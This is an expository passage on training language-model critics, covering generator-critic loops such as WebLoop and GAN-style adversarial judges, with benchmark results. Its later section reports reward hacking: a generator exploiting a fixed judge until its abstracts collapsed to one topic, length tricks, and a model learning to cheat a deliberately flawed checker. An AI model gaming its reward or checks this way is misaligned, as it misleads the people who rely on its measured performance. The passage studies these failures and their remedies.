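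| Draft and revision | Reward for a right revision | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. They behaved alike because, for any given draft, they differ only by a constant and therefore favor the same comments. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. The critic gains 1 for repairing a wrong answer and loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right one, so when unsure, it does best to demand changes. With each reward, the critic became better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

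Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first rewards the critic only for a correct verdict on the draft. The second rewards it when the revision is correct, gives a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On the MATH benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 36.9% of the problems alone and 44.2% after one revision guided by a critic trained only by fine-tuning. With the two-stage critic, it solved 48.6%, and the critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time, up from 66.5%. Skipping the first stage lowered the result by one point.

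Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, extended this approach to all the roles. In their system, WebLoop, one set of weights serves as the generator, the critic and a refiner that revises the page. For each website task, the generator writes three drafts, and the program runs them in a browser and picks the middle-scoring one that still has faults. The critic writes three critiques of it from the code and the requirements, without seeing the test results. The refiner then writes three revisions for each critique, and the browser tests those too. Two numbers measure a critique $c$:

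$$D(c) = 1 - \text{false-approval rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

$$H(c) = \text{average score of its revisions} - \text{score of the draft}$$

The rates in $D$ are calculated over the requirements of one page. A critic that rejects everything or approves everything gets a $D$ of 0. The critic's reward is $D$ for the first 15 updates and $H + 0.2D$ after that. Using $H$ alone, or both from the start, gave worse results.

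On WebRise, a benchmark that tests how websites behave, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as follows:

| Training | First draft | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Writing and revising, without a critic | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| All three roles | 39.1 | 41.5 |

Training mostly improved the first draft. Revision added 2.6 points before training and 2.4 afterward, though a better draft leaves less to repair. A trained critic improved the final score by only 1.5 points over training without one. The gain was much larger on a second benchmark, WebGen-Bench, where accuracy after revision was 38.9% with the critic and 26.7% without.

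To test whether both roles were learning, Meng and colleagues saved the model after 20, 30 and 45 updates and mixed the versions, using one as the critic and another as the generator and refiner. The score was 38.4 when both came from update 20 and 41.5 when both came from update 45. Using a later version in either role raised the score, whichever version filled the other. However, the generator and refiner always came from the same version, so the test doesn't show whether the gains from later generators came from better first drafts or better repairs.

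Most writing, unlike a website, can't be checked with tests. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a critic only if its comment identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves. The writer then learns from the successful revisions. Training alternates between the two so that the critic's advice stays within what the writer can do.

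### Which of these systems are GANs

| System | What the judge learns to do | Aims | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial distillation | Tell the teacher's answers from the student's | Opposed | Both |
| Bou and colleagues' method | Tell reference answers from generated ones | Opposed | Both |
| TraceForge | Tell real reasoning traces from generated ones | Opposed | Both |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | The same for slices, and predict correct answers | Partly opposed | Both |
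| Critique-RL | Judge drafts correctly and improve revisions | Shared | The critic |
| WebLoop | The same | Shared | Both, as one model |

None of these systems is a GAN if the term requires the discriminator to pass derivatives to the generator. Generative adversarial distillation and the method of Bou and colleagues do meet a looser definition that requires only real samples, opposed objectives and learning on both sides. TraceForge is close, but its generator learns from preference pairs instead of the critic's score. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner is a hybrid because both of its models also receive rewards tied to correct answers.

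Two models can take turns training without forming a GAN. DeepSeekMath-V2 alternated between improving its verifier and its proof generator, but the verifier learned to score proofs accurately rather than to identify who wrote them. WebLoop trains all its roles in a single update, toward a shared goal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) is adversarial but is not a GAN either. One model writes increasingly fine-grained criteria to expose gaps in another's answers, and no collection of real samples constrains those criteria.

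### Exploiting a judge that keeps learning

A generator can exploit a fixed judge for as long as training lasts. Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write abstracts of scientific papers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge providing the reward. Haiku was told that the real abstracts were biomedical and was shown one next to each generated abstract. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that learned alongside the generator, the abstracts stayed varied and nearly all were biomedical. The two judges also differed in that Haiku had never trained on the real abstracts. The frozen discriminator in the distillation experiment is therefore cleaner evidence of the effect of freezing the judge.

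If the evaluator keeps learning, each of the generator's tricks works only for a while. Once the generator starts writing overlong answers, the evaluator learns to treat length as a sign of the generator's work and lowers the score. The generator can then find another trick. In Bou and colleagues' experiment with grant proposals, the evaluator's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered as this happened. Old examples in its training data helped it keep recognizing earlier tricks.

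The discriminator still learns only what real samples look like, so it may not learn whether an output is correct. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs, using a discriminator that had learned from human repairs. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate. When the researchers multiplied that score by the result of the program's tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

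The combination also protects against a flawed checker. Damani and colleagues tested this on a version of Countdown-Code with a deliberately flawed checker. A model trained on the checker alone learned to cheat it. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little cheating, presumably because cheating solutions don't look like human ones.

Cooperative training lacks this protection. WebLoop's critic improves, but all three roles are rewarded based on the same browser tests, which never change. If the tests pass a broken feature, the generator gets no reward for repairing it, and the critic loses reward for pointing it out. Meng and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts matched those of two human reviewers 88% and 90% of the time on 300 cases. The two reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time, so the tests were nearly as reliable as a person. Even so,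 a team that trains a cooperative pair should measure the result with a check that was not used in training.
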